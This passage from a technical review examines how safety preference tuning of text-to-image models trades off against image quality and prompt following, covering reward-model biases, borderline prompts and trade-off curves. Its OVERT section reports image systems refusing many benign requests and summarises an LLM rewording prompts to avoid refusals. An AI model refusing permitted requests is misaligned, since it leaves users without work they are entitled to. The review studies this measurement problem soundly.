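AlignGuard's results only partly resemble this pattern. Its losses on colours and spatial relations were small enough to be chance, and its clearest losses were in objects, people and activities. But TIFA doesn't separate prompts with one object from prompts with two, so AlignGuard's 3.3-point loss on objects could include failures on two-object prompts, the kind erasure causes most reliably. Running GenEval's 99 two-object prompts on the tuned model would settle this with little compute, especially on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gets about half of them right before tuning.

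Researchers are starting to run such tests routinely. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared testing library for twelve erasure methods that includes TIFA alongside FID and CLIP score. The library still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scores 0.42 on the full GenEval test. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines prompts and images during generation, reaches 0.94 and draws two requested objects every time. Systems at that level can place objects and pair them with the right colours, skills that the older models lacked. The published results on safety preference tuning don't show whether these systems would keep those skills after tuning.

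## Aesthetic and human-preference scores

A picture can match its prompt and still be ugly, so many papers report an aesthetic or preference score alongside FID and CLIP score. On harmless prompts, safety tuning has moved these scores in different directions. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP score and its ImageReward, a preference score, but slightly raised its aesthetic score, so a paper that reported only the aesthetic score would have missed the declines. T2I-SPO, another safety method, raised ImageReward above the base model's level, but it also trained the model to make better pictures in general, which could hide a loss from the safety training.

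### How the four scores work

Most aesthetic scores come from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION, built in 2022. It is a small network that uses CLIP's vector for an image to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. It never receives the prompt. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced its training data to about 429,000 rated images. About 60 percent came from an English-language photography competition site. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. Schuhmann chose the network's design and the mix of data largely by his own taste.

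PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward do receive the prompt, and each learns from people's choices between images made for the same prompt. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Its score for image $x$ and prompt $c$ is

$$s(x, c) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

where the two $E$s are CLIP's vectors and $T$ is a learned constant. The predicted chance that a user prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ is $\sigma(s(x_1,c) - s(x_2,c))$, and training brings these predictions closer to what users actually chose. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected the choices through a web app in which people typed their own prompts and clicked on the better of two images. They trained PickScore on 583,747 examples.

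On new prompts, PickScore predicted which of two pictures a user would choose with 70.5 percent accuracy. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who had not written the prompts, scored 68.0 percent. The LAION aesthetic predictor scored 56.8 percent, the same as random guessing, which is above 50 percent here because of how the test counts ties.

ImageReward builds on BLIP, another model of images and text. In *ImageReward*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), trained annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons. They first rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness. Under the guidelines, they had to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one that matched the prompt better. On unsafe prompts, ImageReward may therefore favour a safe model that disregards the prompt.

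HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model. Its annotators ranked images by quality and by how well they matched the prompt, with quality taking precedence, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A beautiful image that leaves out part of the prompt can therefore rank above a less attractive one that follows it fully.

Kirstain and colleagues make a good case for using preference scores instead of FID. They generated images for 100 COCO captions with three models at three settings each, and had people rank the results. The models' win rates under PickScore correlated with their win rates among people at 0.917. The correlation for FID was −0.900, so the models people liked best tended to have the worst FID. Kirstain and colleagues suspect this is because people prefer vivid pictures, which look less like COCO's photographs.

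### AlignGuard's scores on harmless prompts

In the paper that introduces T2I-SPO, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the base model, using three sets of harmless prompts and five automatic scores. The table gives three of the scores for prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Score | Base model | AlignGuard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.161 | −0.106 | −0.267 |
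| CLIP score | 27.5 | 25.9 | −1.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.43 | 5.47 | +0.04 |

The same pattern appeared on the other two sets, HPD (the prompts that accompany HPSv2) and DrawBench (prompts that Google researchers wrote to test difficult requests).

AlignGuard's fall of 0.267 in ImageReward is substantial. On prompts from real users, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 0.134 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.246 for the newer version 2.1. AlignGuard's fall is more than twice that difference, although the prompts were not the same. If every pair of images differed by 0.267, ImageReward's training formula would predict that people choose the base model's picture over AlignGuard's about 57 percent of the time.

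The aesthetic score rose by only 0.04. When Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, the median portrait scored 5.90, the median landscape 5.87 and the median abstract painting 4.94. The rise is therefore about as large as the difference between portraits and landscapes. It is weak evidence that AlignGuard made pictures more attractive, and no evidence that it made them less so.

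These results are consistent with each other if AlignGuard's images look about as good as before but show less of what the prompt describes. The aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt, so it can't detect that a requested tulip is missing. CLIP score and ImageReward do use the prompt, and both fell. This agrees with the TIFA results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the tuned model more often left out objects or showed the wrong activity.

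ImageReward's preference for harmless images is unlikely to explain the fall, because any effect it had should have raised the safer model's score.

### What the scores reward by mistake

The LAION predictor gives higher scores to realistic pictures of cities, landscapes and people. Nearly every street scene by the French painter Édouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while only one of 762 works by Picasso did. Mood may also affect the scores, because entries in contests with themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings on the photography site, and Schuhmann used those ratings without adjusting for the theme. A network trained on them could learn to score frightening pictures lower, and so give a tuned model a higher score for brightening a gloomy scene.

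#### Attractive faces

Preference scores can also reward a model for disregarding the prompt. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 features at a time. Increased attractiveness correlated at 0.68 with the score from HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, and at 0.64 with PickScore. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, and it disappeared when the researchers gave ImageReward a detailed caption for each picture.

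The annotators' instructions may explain the difference. Pick-a-Pic's annotators were told to "Click the image you personally prefer", while ImageReward's had to consider alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. Mannering and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having 47 people rank sets of faces by either aesthetic preference or image quality. Under both instructions, people favoured the faces they found attractive, but less strongly when asked about quality.

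In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues gave the image generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They then used ReNO, which raises a chosen score by adjusting the starting noise without changing the generator's weights. As they raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.284 to 0.348, the faces' predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the images stopped matching the prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found more generally that scoring models penalise deliberately ugly images even when the prompt asks for them.

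This bias could make safety tuning look better than it is. AlignGuard trains on images generated from very positive prompts, which may contain more smiling, attractive people than usual. If the tuned model also generates more such people, its PickScore and HPSv2 results could rise enough to hide a loss in prompt following.

#### Exposed skin

A preference for exposed skin would have the opposite effect and make safe models look worse. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO and found evidence of such a preference. Their prompts described people doing ordinary things, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". They adjusted the starting noise to raise each of several scores in turn, then checked the pictures with a classifier for sexual content and measured how much of each person's visible area was bare skin.

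PickScore increased both measures more than any other score did. The share of pictures that the classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some of the women ended up nude, although nothing in the prompts called for it. The researchers counted even the classifier's "low" category as flagged, so many of the flagged pictures may have been only mildly suggestive.

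The bias may come from the Pick-a-Pic data. Kirstain and colleagues blocked sexual phrases and banned users who generated such content, but they acknowledge that some sexual images remain in the dataset.

A safety-tuned model that dresses people more fully could therefore lose PickScore on harmless prompts without making worse pictures, which would inflate the measured alignment tax. Nobody has shown how large this effect is. ReNO pushes a score as high as it can, so its results show the direction of the preference for skin but not how much it changes scores in ordinary comparisons. Researchers could find out by reporting results separately for prompts with and without people. If a tuned model lost PickScore on portraits but not on landscapes, the preference for skin would be a likely cause.

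An ImageReward bias toward bare skin probably doesn't explain AlignGuard's lower ImageReward score, because AlignGuard also lost points on TIFA, which doesn't reward bare skin. Some bias is still possible, since optimising for ImageReward increased flagged content more for women than for men on one of the three generators.

Evidence conflicts on how the LAION predictor scores nudity. Nude paintings in WikiArt had a median score of 5.45, well below the 5.90 for portraits, though the two groups may also differ in style. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for the aesthetic score, they saw the same gap between women and men on that one generator.

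#### Blur

A score meant to measure quality should fall when a picture gets blurrier. Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested this by blurring 210 photographs of real faces by different amounts. The LAION predictor and ImageReward scored the blurred versions lower, but PickScore scored strongly blurred versions higher than the originals.

HPSv2 also scored the blurred photographs slightly higher. The effect was only about 0.013 on the study's index, compared with 0.35 for PickScore, but HPSv2's scores span a much narrower range. When Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from one prompt with each of three models, the standard deviation of the HPSv2.1 scores was about 0.01 to 0.02. An effect of 0.013 could therefore change which of two models scores higher.

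These were photographs with the bare caption "a photo", while PickScore was trained on generated images with fuller prompts. Xu also found that changes in skin tone often affected the scores differently for real and generated faces, so the preference for blur may not carry over to generated images either. If it does, PickScore could miss the kind of damage that makes petals look smeared.

### T2I-SPO's combined reward

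T2I-SPO tries to protect image quality by making it part of the training goal. It gives each image a reward equal to its quality minus a penalty for being unsafe:

$$R(x, c) = Q(x, c) - \lambda\, C(x, c)$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of image $x$ for prompt $c$, $C$ is its safety cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much quality the developer will give up for safety. For two images with the same prompt, the difference in reward is

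$$R_1 - R_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2) - \lambda\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

As an invented example, suppose an unsafe image has a quality of 22 and a cost of 1, while its safe partner has a quality of 21 and a cost of 0. The unsafe image has the higher reward when $\lambda = 0.5$, 21.5 against 21, but the safe one does when $\lambda = 2$, 21 against 20.

Ruan and colleagues also added 2,495 pairs from Pick-a-Pic in which both images are safe. When the two images have equal costs, the $\lambda$ term disappears and the preference depends only on quality, so training on these pairs is ordinary preference tuning.

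On Pick-a-Pic prompts, T2I-SPO scored 0.282 on ImageReward, compared with 0.161 for the base model and −0.106 for AlignGuard. But its CLIP score was below the base model's on all three prompt sets. By these measures, people would like T2I-SPO's images slightly more often than the base model's, but the images match their prompts slightly less well.

The safety training may still have reduced image quality or prompt following, because the images in the added pairs could have raised the score on their own. They come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The last is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred to version 2.1. Copying such images can improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 a great deal. Fu and colleagues' plain fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic brought it to 0.66 on ImageReward. They used far more data, so 0.66 is not a fair target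 for T2I-SPO, but it shows that gains from the images alone can be much larger than T2I-SPO's gain of 0.121.

To separate the two effects, Ruan and colleagues would have needed a control model tuned on only the 2,495 safe pairs, with the same settings and number of steps. If the control scored 0.40 on ImageReward, for example, the alignment tax would be about 0.12, even though T2I-SPO scores higher than the base model.

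The control would also help explain the lower CLIP score, which the safety training may not have caused. The quality labels came from PickScore, and Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes scores a prettier image above one that follows the prompt more faithfully. Training on those labels could make a model's images prettier but less faithful to the prompt.

### Training and testing on the same score

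T2I-SPO's training data was labelled with PickScore, so a higher PickScore after training is weak evidence of better pictures. The score would rise whether the model had learned what people like or had learned PickScore's mistakes, such as rating attractive faces too highly. Testing on Pick-a-Pic prompts gives the model a further advantage, because its added training pairs came from the same collection.

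ImageReward is a better test because T2I-SPO did not train on it, and it differs in architecture, annotators and instructions. But the two scores are not fully independent, since both are based on human comparisons of images and both are somewhat higher for attractive faces. The LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 are even more closely related, because all three build on CLIP. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore and plain CLIP to select the best of 100 images, the PickScore selection had the higher aesthetic score for 68.5 percent of prompts. A model trained to raise its PickScore will probably improve on the aesthetic score as well, so when several of these scores rise together, they may all reflect the same improvement.

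The developers' own tests of these scores have a similar problem, because each score did best on data like the data it was trained on. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward ranked six image generators in the same order as people did, but those people were the researchers themselves, following the rules they had written for ImageReward's annotators. Kirstain and colleagues compared 45 combinations of models and settings using the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. ImageReward's correlation with those choices was only 0.49, against 0.79 for PickScore, which was trained on choices from the same app.

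Researchers can reduce this problem by training on one score and testing with measures that work differently. TIFA and GenEval are suitable for testing prompt following. The most direct way to test image quality is to ask people to judge the images.

### AlignGuard's human study

Liu and colleagues recruited 23 volunteers to judge images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without various kinds of safety tuning, for 70 randomly chosen prompts. For the 35 unsafe prompts, the volunteers judged whether the images were free of gore, sex and other offensive content. For the other 35, which were harmless COCO captions, they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the image followed its prompt.

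On the harmless prompts, the volunteers rated AlignGuard slightly higher than the untuned model, although it scored lower on CLIP score, ImageReward and TIFA. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to better image quality, because the safe images in the training pairs tend to be visually pleasing.

If that explanation is right, the ratings did not measure prompt following alone. The volunteers were asked whether the image respected the prompt, so a more attractive picture should score higher only if its looks influenced them. This is plausible, because Mannering and colleagues' participants favoured attractive faces even when asked to judge only image quality.

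The sample was also too small to detect the loss that other tests found. On TIFA, AlignGuard's images led to about one extra wrong answer for every five images, which would be only seven across 35 images. This is a rough estimate because the TIFA test used Stable Diffusion 2.1. A volunteer giving each picture one overall rating could easily overlook a few missing details, and with so few prompts a slight preference could be chance. The COCO captions were also short descriptions of everyday scenes, while the automatic scores fell on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where users ask for things like a panda as a mad scientist.

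The study is evidence against a large loss on simple requests, since volunteers would probably have noticed if the tuned model often drew the wrong thing. It provides little evidence about image quality, because nobody asked the volunteers which of the harmless pictures looked better. A stronger study would use several hundred prompts and show judges unlabeled pictures from the base and tuned models side by side. The judges would record separately whether each requested object and action was present and which picture looked better. Ideally they would be the people who wrote the prompts, since the outsiders in Kirstain and colleagues' study were often wrong about which picture the user preferred.

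## Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

The measured loss in image quality and prompt following after safety tuning depends on which benign prompts researchers choose. Most studies use COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes with buses, pizzas and bathrooms. A model could get much worse at depicting classical nudes, surgical diagrams or breastfeeding mothers with little change in its COCO scores. No published study seems to have tested preference-tuned models on a set of such borderline requests. Research on concept erasure suggests that performance drops more on these requests than on everyday scenes, but not how much more.

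### Why everyday captions can hide the loss

Suppose a share $q$ of the test prompts resembles unsafe ones. If the tuned model loses $c_{\text{near}}$ points on those prompts and $c_{\text{far}}$ points on the rest, the reported cost is

$$q\,c_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{far}}$$

COCO includes some captions about kitchen knives and swimmers. Suppose such captions make up 1 percent of the total, and the model loses 50 points on them and 1 point on everything else. The reported average loss would be about 1.5 points. For a museum that asks for nudes and battle scenes half the time, the same model would lose an average of 25.5 points.

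Recent work still tests harmless requests with general prompts. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to train fast image generators not to produce nudity, and tests them on 1,000 benign prompts from LAION's captions.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of safety pairs, so its results are only a comparison, but its method shows how a borderline prompt can be misclassified. It computes a direction $v_{\text{safe}}$ from the average vector of some unsafe descriptions to the average vector of some safe ones. A prompt with vector $z$ counts as unsafe if its score, $z \cdot v_{\text{safe}}$, is negative. For those prompts, training rewards images that match a version of the prompt shifted toward the safe descriptions. If a request for a breastfeeding mother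 scored −0.01, it would get the same shift as a pornographic request, but at 0.01 it would get none.

After tuning, nudity detections in the model's images fell from 646 to 15, and its GenEval score rose from 42.08 to 47.83 percent. But GenEval's prompts describe things like three dogs, and Kumar and colleagues included prompts in that style in the training, so the higher score is not evidence that the model can still draw a breastfeeding mother.

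### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Researchers have measured how erasing one concept from an image generator affects related concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined 79 everyday objects from COCO with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They then erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods and checked whether the model could still draw everything else.

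Before erasure, the model drew what was requested about 92 percent of the time. Afterwards, it did so for 53 to 68 percent of the prompts that erasure was not supposed to affect, depending on the erasure method and on which model judged the images. Accuracy fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

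After erasure, models also attached attributes to the wrong object more often. For example, a model with "bench" erased drew a wooden bird when prompted for a wooden bench and a bird. On prompts that paired an erased object with a preserved one, the preserved object took on the erased object's attribute about 36 percent of the time before erasure and 52 to 62 percent afterwards.

RECE, one of the six methods, lost only 2 percent on TIFA when Yousaf and colleagues tested a version with nudity removed. In tests by Saha and colleagues, its accuracy on preserved concepts fell from 92 percent to about 59 percent. The two groups erased different things, so the test prompts don't explain the whole gap, but a good score on a general test doesn't guarantee that a method leaves concepts related to the erased one intact.

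It is less clear how far the damage spreads. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the impact of erasing a concept "sparse and localized", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 25 to 40 points averaged over all preserved concepts. One possible reason is that Saha and colleagues reuse the same nine attribute words in their prompts, so even a distant object such as a red fork shares a word with an erased red car. If the damage is localized, a benign test set will miss it almost completely unless it includes the neighbouring concepts that are affected.

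*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also found that erasing a concept damaged other concepts least when the erased concept was redirected to a closely related one, rather than to an unrelated one or to nothing. This supports using safety pairs whose two images are closely matched, and is consistent with the poor results Liu and colleagues got from black images.

For safety preference tuning, a neighbour could be a prompt with similar wording or a picture that looks similar. AlignGuard ties its training to prompts, so a request for a butcher cutting up a carcass might produce a worse picture because it shares words with violent prompts. DUO's loss contains no prompt, and its nudity pairs contrast bare skin with clothes. DUO is therefore more likely to damage pictures of swimwear and breastfeeding, however innocently the prompt is worded. *Erasing More Than Intended?*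 (2025) reports this kind of damage from concept erasure, which made pictures of visually similar concepts less recognisable and added artifacts. Saha and colleagues left people out of their test, so their results offer no direct evidence about bodies.

### OVERT and refused requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of borderline but harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, which is when a system rejects a harmless request because it looks risky. One example is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

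Cheng and colleagues started from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and had a language model turn them into image requests. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild or too odd, the model wrote new prompts. The model then screened out harmful prompts. In each category, people who checked samples of the remaining prompts judged more than 92 percent of them benign. The team then kept the prompts that Chameleon-7B, an open model, refused most often in eight attempts. This left 4,600 benign prompts in nine categories, including sexual content, violence, self-harm and copyright. The team also made 1,785 harmful prompts by rewriting some of the benign ones.

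The table shows averages for the five systems tested. A harmful prompt counts as handled safely if the system refused it or returned an image that at least two of three AI judges classified as harmless.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
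| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Refusals were much more common in some categories. Imagen 3 refused 68 percent of the benign prompts related to sexual content, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5 percent of those related to violence. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that were likely to be refused.

They report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, and call this a fundamental trade-off. That correlation appears to count each system's results in four broad groups of categories as separate points. Across the five averages in the table, the correlation is 0.7, and without Stable Diffusion 3.5 it is 0.4. Five systems are too few to show whether the trade-off is fundamental, but DALL-E 3's API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro while handling more harmful ones safely. Some refusals also added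 no safety. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 percent of the benign prompts and only 58.4 percent of the harmful ones.

*OVERT* tested whole products with their filters and deliberately left out safety fine-tuning, so its results don't show what a model loses when it is tuned for safety. Its scoring wouldn't work for tuned models either, because it counts a refusal only when the system returns no image or a fully masked one. A safety-tuned model nearly always returns a picture, so it could clothe every nude figure and remove every weapon and still have a refusal rate of zero.

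A low refusal rate can hide such a loss. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword the benign prompts to reduce refusals. For prompts related to illegal activities, the DALL-E 3 website's refusal rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent. But only 44 percent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

The prompts would still be useful for testing tuned models, though they resemble unsafe requests mostly in wording. Cheng and colleagues excluded prompts like "a baby asleep in red paint" because people use them to get violent-looking images past a filter. That makes sense for a study of refusals, but it rules out some of the look-alikes, such as stage blood, that a visually trained model is most likely to get wrong.

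### The "Sleeping Venus"

Anyone who compiles a set of borderline prompts has to decide which ones are harmless. Ruan and colleagues' paper on T2I-SPO contains a hard case, the "Sleeping Venus", Giorgione's painting from about 1510 of a naked goddess asleep in a landscape. If a user asks for this painting, a safety-tuned model might draw the goddess in a dress.

The picture fails to follow the prompt on any definition of harm. What the definitions disagree about is whether that failure is a cost.

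Adding the dress is a success if all nudity is harmful. The usual safety measure, IP, comes close to treating it that way, since one of its two classifiers detects nudity whatever the reason for it. Standard collections of unsafe prompts also tend to count artistic nudity as unsafe. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports that prompts in I2P, a widely used collection of 4,703, often produce nudity through artistic or mythological framing, and that the untuned model's pictures look classical or painterly. On such a test, a model gets a better safety score for putting clothes on a Venus.

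*OVERT* defines sexual content as material meant to cause sexual excitement or promote sexual services. By that definition, a request for a famous Renaissance painting of a nude Venus is probably benign, so adding a dress would be a failure. However, Cheng and colleagues also expect benign prompts to produce images suitable for a general audience, and people disagree about whether a nude Venus is suitable.

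In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, 90 describe everyday scenes and 10 ask for famous nudes. The base model follows 72 of the everyday prompts and 8 of the prompts for nudes, while the tuned model follows 71 of the everyday prompts and none of the others.

| Definition of harm | Benign prompts | Base model | Tuned model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nudity | 90 | 80.0% | 78.9% | 1.1 points |
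| Only nudity meant to arouse | 100 | 80.0% | 71.0% | 9.0 points |

Under the first definition, the eight lost nudes also count as a safety gain, so the choice of definition changes both sides of the trade-off. Reporting the nudes separately would let readers apply their own definition.

### A boundary for each user

A third answer is that the right output depends on the user. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* contrasts a medical educator, who needs accurate anatomy, with a parent who wants a strict filter, and trains a single model to serve both.

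The training data covers 1,000 simulated users. A program gave each user an age, gender, religion and state of health, and a language model inferred which content that user would ban or allow. If a user bans a concept, the safe image in the pair is preferred, as in ordinary safety tuning. If the user allows the concept and the prompt asks for it, the unsafe image is preferred. A small added network feeds the user's profile into the image generator. In the paper's examples, profiles ban or allow whole categories, such as violence, so someone who accepts Giorgione's nudes but not pornography would need a finer setting.

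The table compares the most permissive of five test profiles with the strictest. IP comes from the paper's own unsafe prompts, and the other scores come from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Model | Version | IP | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base | 0.505 | 0.249 | 4.30 | 33.40 |
| | AlignGuard | 0.430 | 0.251 | 4.23 | 33.25 |
| | Permissive profile | 0.256 | 0.258 | 4.36 | 32.02 |
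| | Strict profile | 0.203 | 0.257 | 4.31 | 31.54 |
| SDXL | Base | 0.580 | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.04 |
| | AlignGuard | 0.465 | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.13 |
| | Permissive profile | 0.390 | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.36 |
| | Strict profile | 0.096 | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.30 |

On SDXL, the permissive profile beats the base model on all three quality scores. The paper credits this to relaxing over-cautious constraints, but the base model has had no safety tuning and so has no such constraints to relax. The gain must come from something else in the training, perhaps the style of the images.

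Comparing the two profiles is more informative, since they share the same weights and training images. Going from permissive to strict on SDXL lowers the CLIP score by 2.06 points and the aesthetic score by 0.54. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the drops are only 0.48 and 0.05. COCO captions contain almost nothing for the model to suppress, so the losses on SDXL suggest that a stricter boundary also affects ordinary pictures. Part of the change may be unrelated to safety. The profiles also describe age, religion and health, and the model may have learned to draw differently for different kinds of people.

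These scores can't show whether the medical educator gets better images of anatomy, because the paper varies the safety boundary but measures quality on captions far from it.

### Testing tuned models near the boundary

Researchers could fill this gap with existing tools and about 300 borderline prompts, some worded like unsafe requests and others whose images would look like unsafe ones. *OVERT* could supply many of the first kind. The second kind would include swimwear, breastfeeding, stage blood and ketchup. Researchers would pair each prompt with an everyday one of similar length and difficulty, for example "an actor covered in stage blood" with "an actor covered in flour".

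The base model, the safety-tuned model and a control model would all draw every prompt from the same starting noise. TIFA-style questions would then check the pictures. Let $A$ be the share of questions a model passes. The extra loss near the boundary is

$$\left(A^{\text{near}}_{\text{control}} - A^{\text{near}}_{\text{tuned}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{far}}_{\text{control}} - A^{\text{far}}_{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

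If the control passes 75 percent of the questions on borderline prompts and the tuned model passes 60 percent, the drop is 15 points. If they pass 80 and 77 percent on everyday prompts, the drop there is 3 points, so the extra loss on borderline prompts is 12 points. With 1,000 independent questions in each set, chance would typically move this difference by roughly 2.8 points, so an extra loss of 12 points would be clear evidence that tuning hurts borderline prompts more, but one of 3 points would not.

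Evaluations should score the questions about the sensitive element separately. If the prompt asks for a nude Venus sleeping in a landscape and the model draws her clothed, the image passes on the woman, the sleep and the landscape and fails only on the nudity, so an overall average would make the censorship look minor. People should also check the answers about the sensitive element, because an AI judge with its own safety training may avoid describing a naked body. For medical drawings, the judges should include clinicians, who would notice anatomical errors in a convincing drawing.

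## Trade-off curves and combined scores

A safety-tuned model's scores depend on how strongly its developers tuned it, so a single published result can show a larger loss in image quality or prompt following than the method requires. AlignGuard's main model lost 1.20 points of CLIP score on harmless captions, but another version lost only 0.17 points and was almost as safe. Most of the loss may therefore have been avoidable, although nobody has repeated the training runs to check. Some researchers combine safety and quality into one score. The ranking of methods can then depend on how they scale each part, and a good combined score can hide a large loss in prompt following.

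### Curves, dominated points and the frontier

A trade-off curve is the set of safety and quality results that developers get by varying one training setting. Each version of the model is a point, with safety on one axis and quality on the other. A point is dominated if another point is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The points that are not dominated form the frontier, and a developer who cares only about those two measures should choose from it.

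The same idea applies to whole methods. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) reports that its method dominates its rivals because it keeps a higher CLIP score at the same rate of successful attacks. The method steers a model during generation instead of tuning it, so its results are only a point of comparison for tuning.

A broken model can score well on safety alone. When Liu and colleagues erased all 723 concepts with UCE, the collapsed model had an IP of 0.02, well below AlignGuard's 0.07. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning when they penalised images only for matching unsafe descriptions. The average unsafe score fell to 0.018, but FID was 167.49.

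Some changes improve the whole curve instead of moving a model along it, as the penalty that Park and colleagues added to DUO did.

### Settings that move a model along the curve

**The constant β.** In Diffusion-DPO, $\beta$ controls how soon a training pair stops affecting the model. The strength of a pair's push on the weights is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)$$

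The $\sigma$ factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.018 once the error on the unsafe image has risen by $4/\beta$ more than the error on the safe one. That gap is ten times as large with $\beta = 500$ as with $\beta = 5000$, so a lower $\beta$ means stronger tuning. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are not directly comparable, because versions of the loss include different extra factors.

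**LoRA rank.** LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$. A $W$ with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns holds about 1.6 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 10,240 at rank 4 and 40,960 at rank 16. A higher rank allows more kinds of change, both wanted and unwanted.

**The safety weight λ.** T2I-SPO, the method of Ruan and colleagues, gives each image a reward of quality minus $\lambda$ times its safety cost. For a pair with an unsafe image $u$ and a safer image $s$, the safer one has the higher reward when

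$$\lambda > \frac{Q_u - Q_s}{C_u - C_s}$$

In the earlier example of images with qualities of 22 and 21, the preference switches at $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ switches more pairs to the safe image. If training uses only which image has the higher reward, raising $\lambda$ past the highest threshold in the data has no further effect, because no pairs are left to switch.

At the low end of this curve, where $\lambda = 0$, the model still trains on all the same images but learns only which ones score higher for quality, whereas a very high $\beta$ keeps the model near its untuned base. The $\lambda = 0$ model therefore serves as a control, and the drop in quality from $\lambda = 0$ to the chosen $\lambda$ directly estimates the alignment tax. The estimate is imperfect because training at $\lambda = 0$ also favors unsafe images that score well.

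AlignGuard has to merge its seven LoRAs, one for each category. Averaging their weights, a method called Model Soups, weakens each one. If seven equally large changes point in unrelated directions, their average is only about $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38 percent, as large as each change.

Liu and colleagues prefer their own method, Co-Merge. They load the seven LoRAs one at a time, run the model on $K$ unsafe prompts, and record how strongly each LoRA neuron responds. At each position in the network, the merged LoRA takes whichever category's neuron responded most strongly on the largest number of prompts. Co-Merge does not average the neurons, so each chosen neuron keeps its full strength.

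Training penalizes a model for moving away from its base model, and developers can also change how they measure that distance. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues) compared seven measures in preference tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no safety component. CLIP score barely differed between them, ranging from 35.8 to 36.3 on a scale of 100. ImageReward varied more, from 0.49 to 0.63, compared with 0.17 for the base model. The choice of measure might matter for safety tuning too, but the experiments didn't test that.

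### A curve for AlignGuard

Liu and colleagues report enough variants of AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw a rough trade-off curve, although they present the results as separate checks on each setting. In the table below, IP comes from unsafe test prompts, and FID and CLIP score come from harmless COCO captions. The main model uses rank 4 and Co-Merge with 100 prompts.

| Version | IP | FID | CLIP score | CLIP loss |
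|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 | |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 | 0.12 |
| Co-Merge, 10 prompts | 0.08 | 70.73 | 33.35 | 0.17 |
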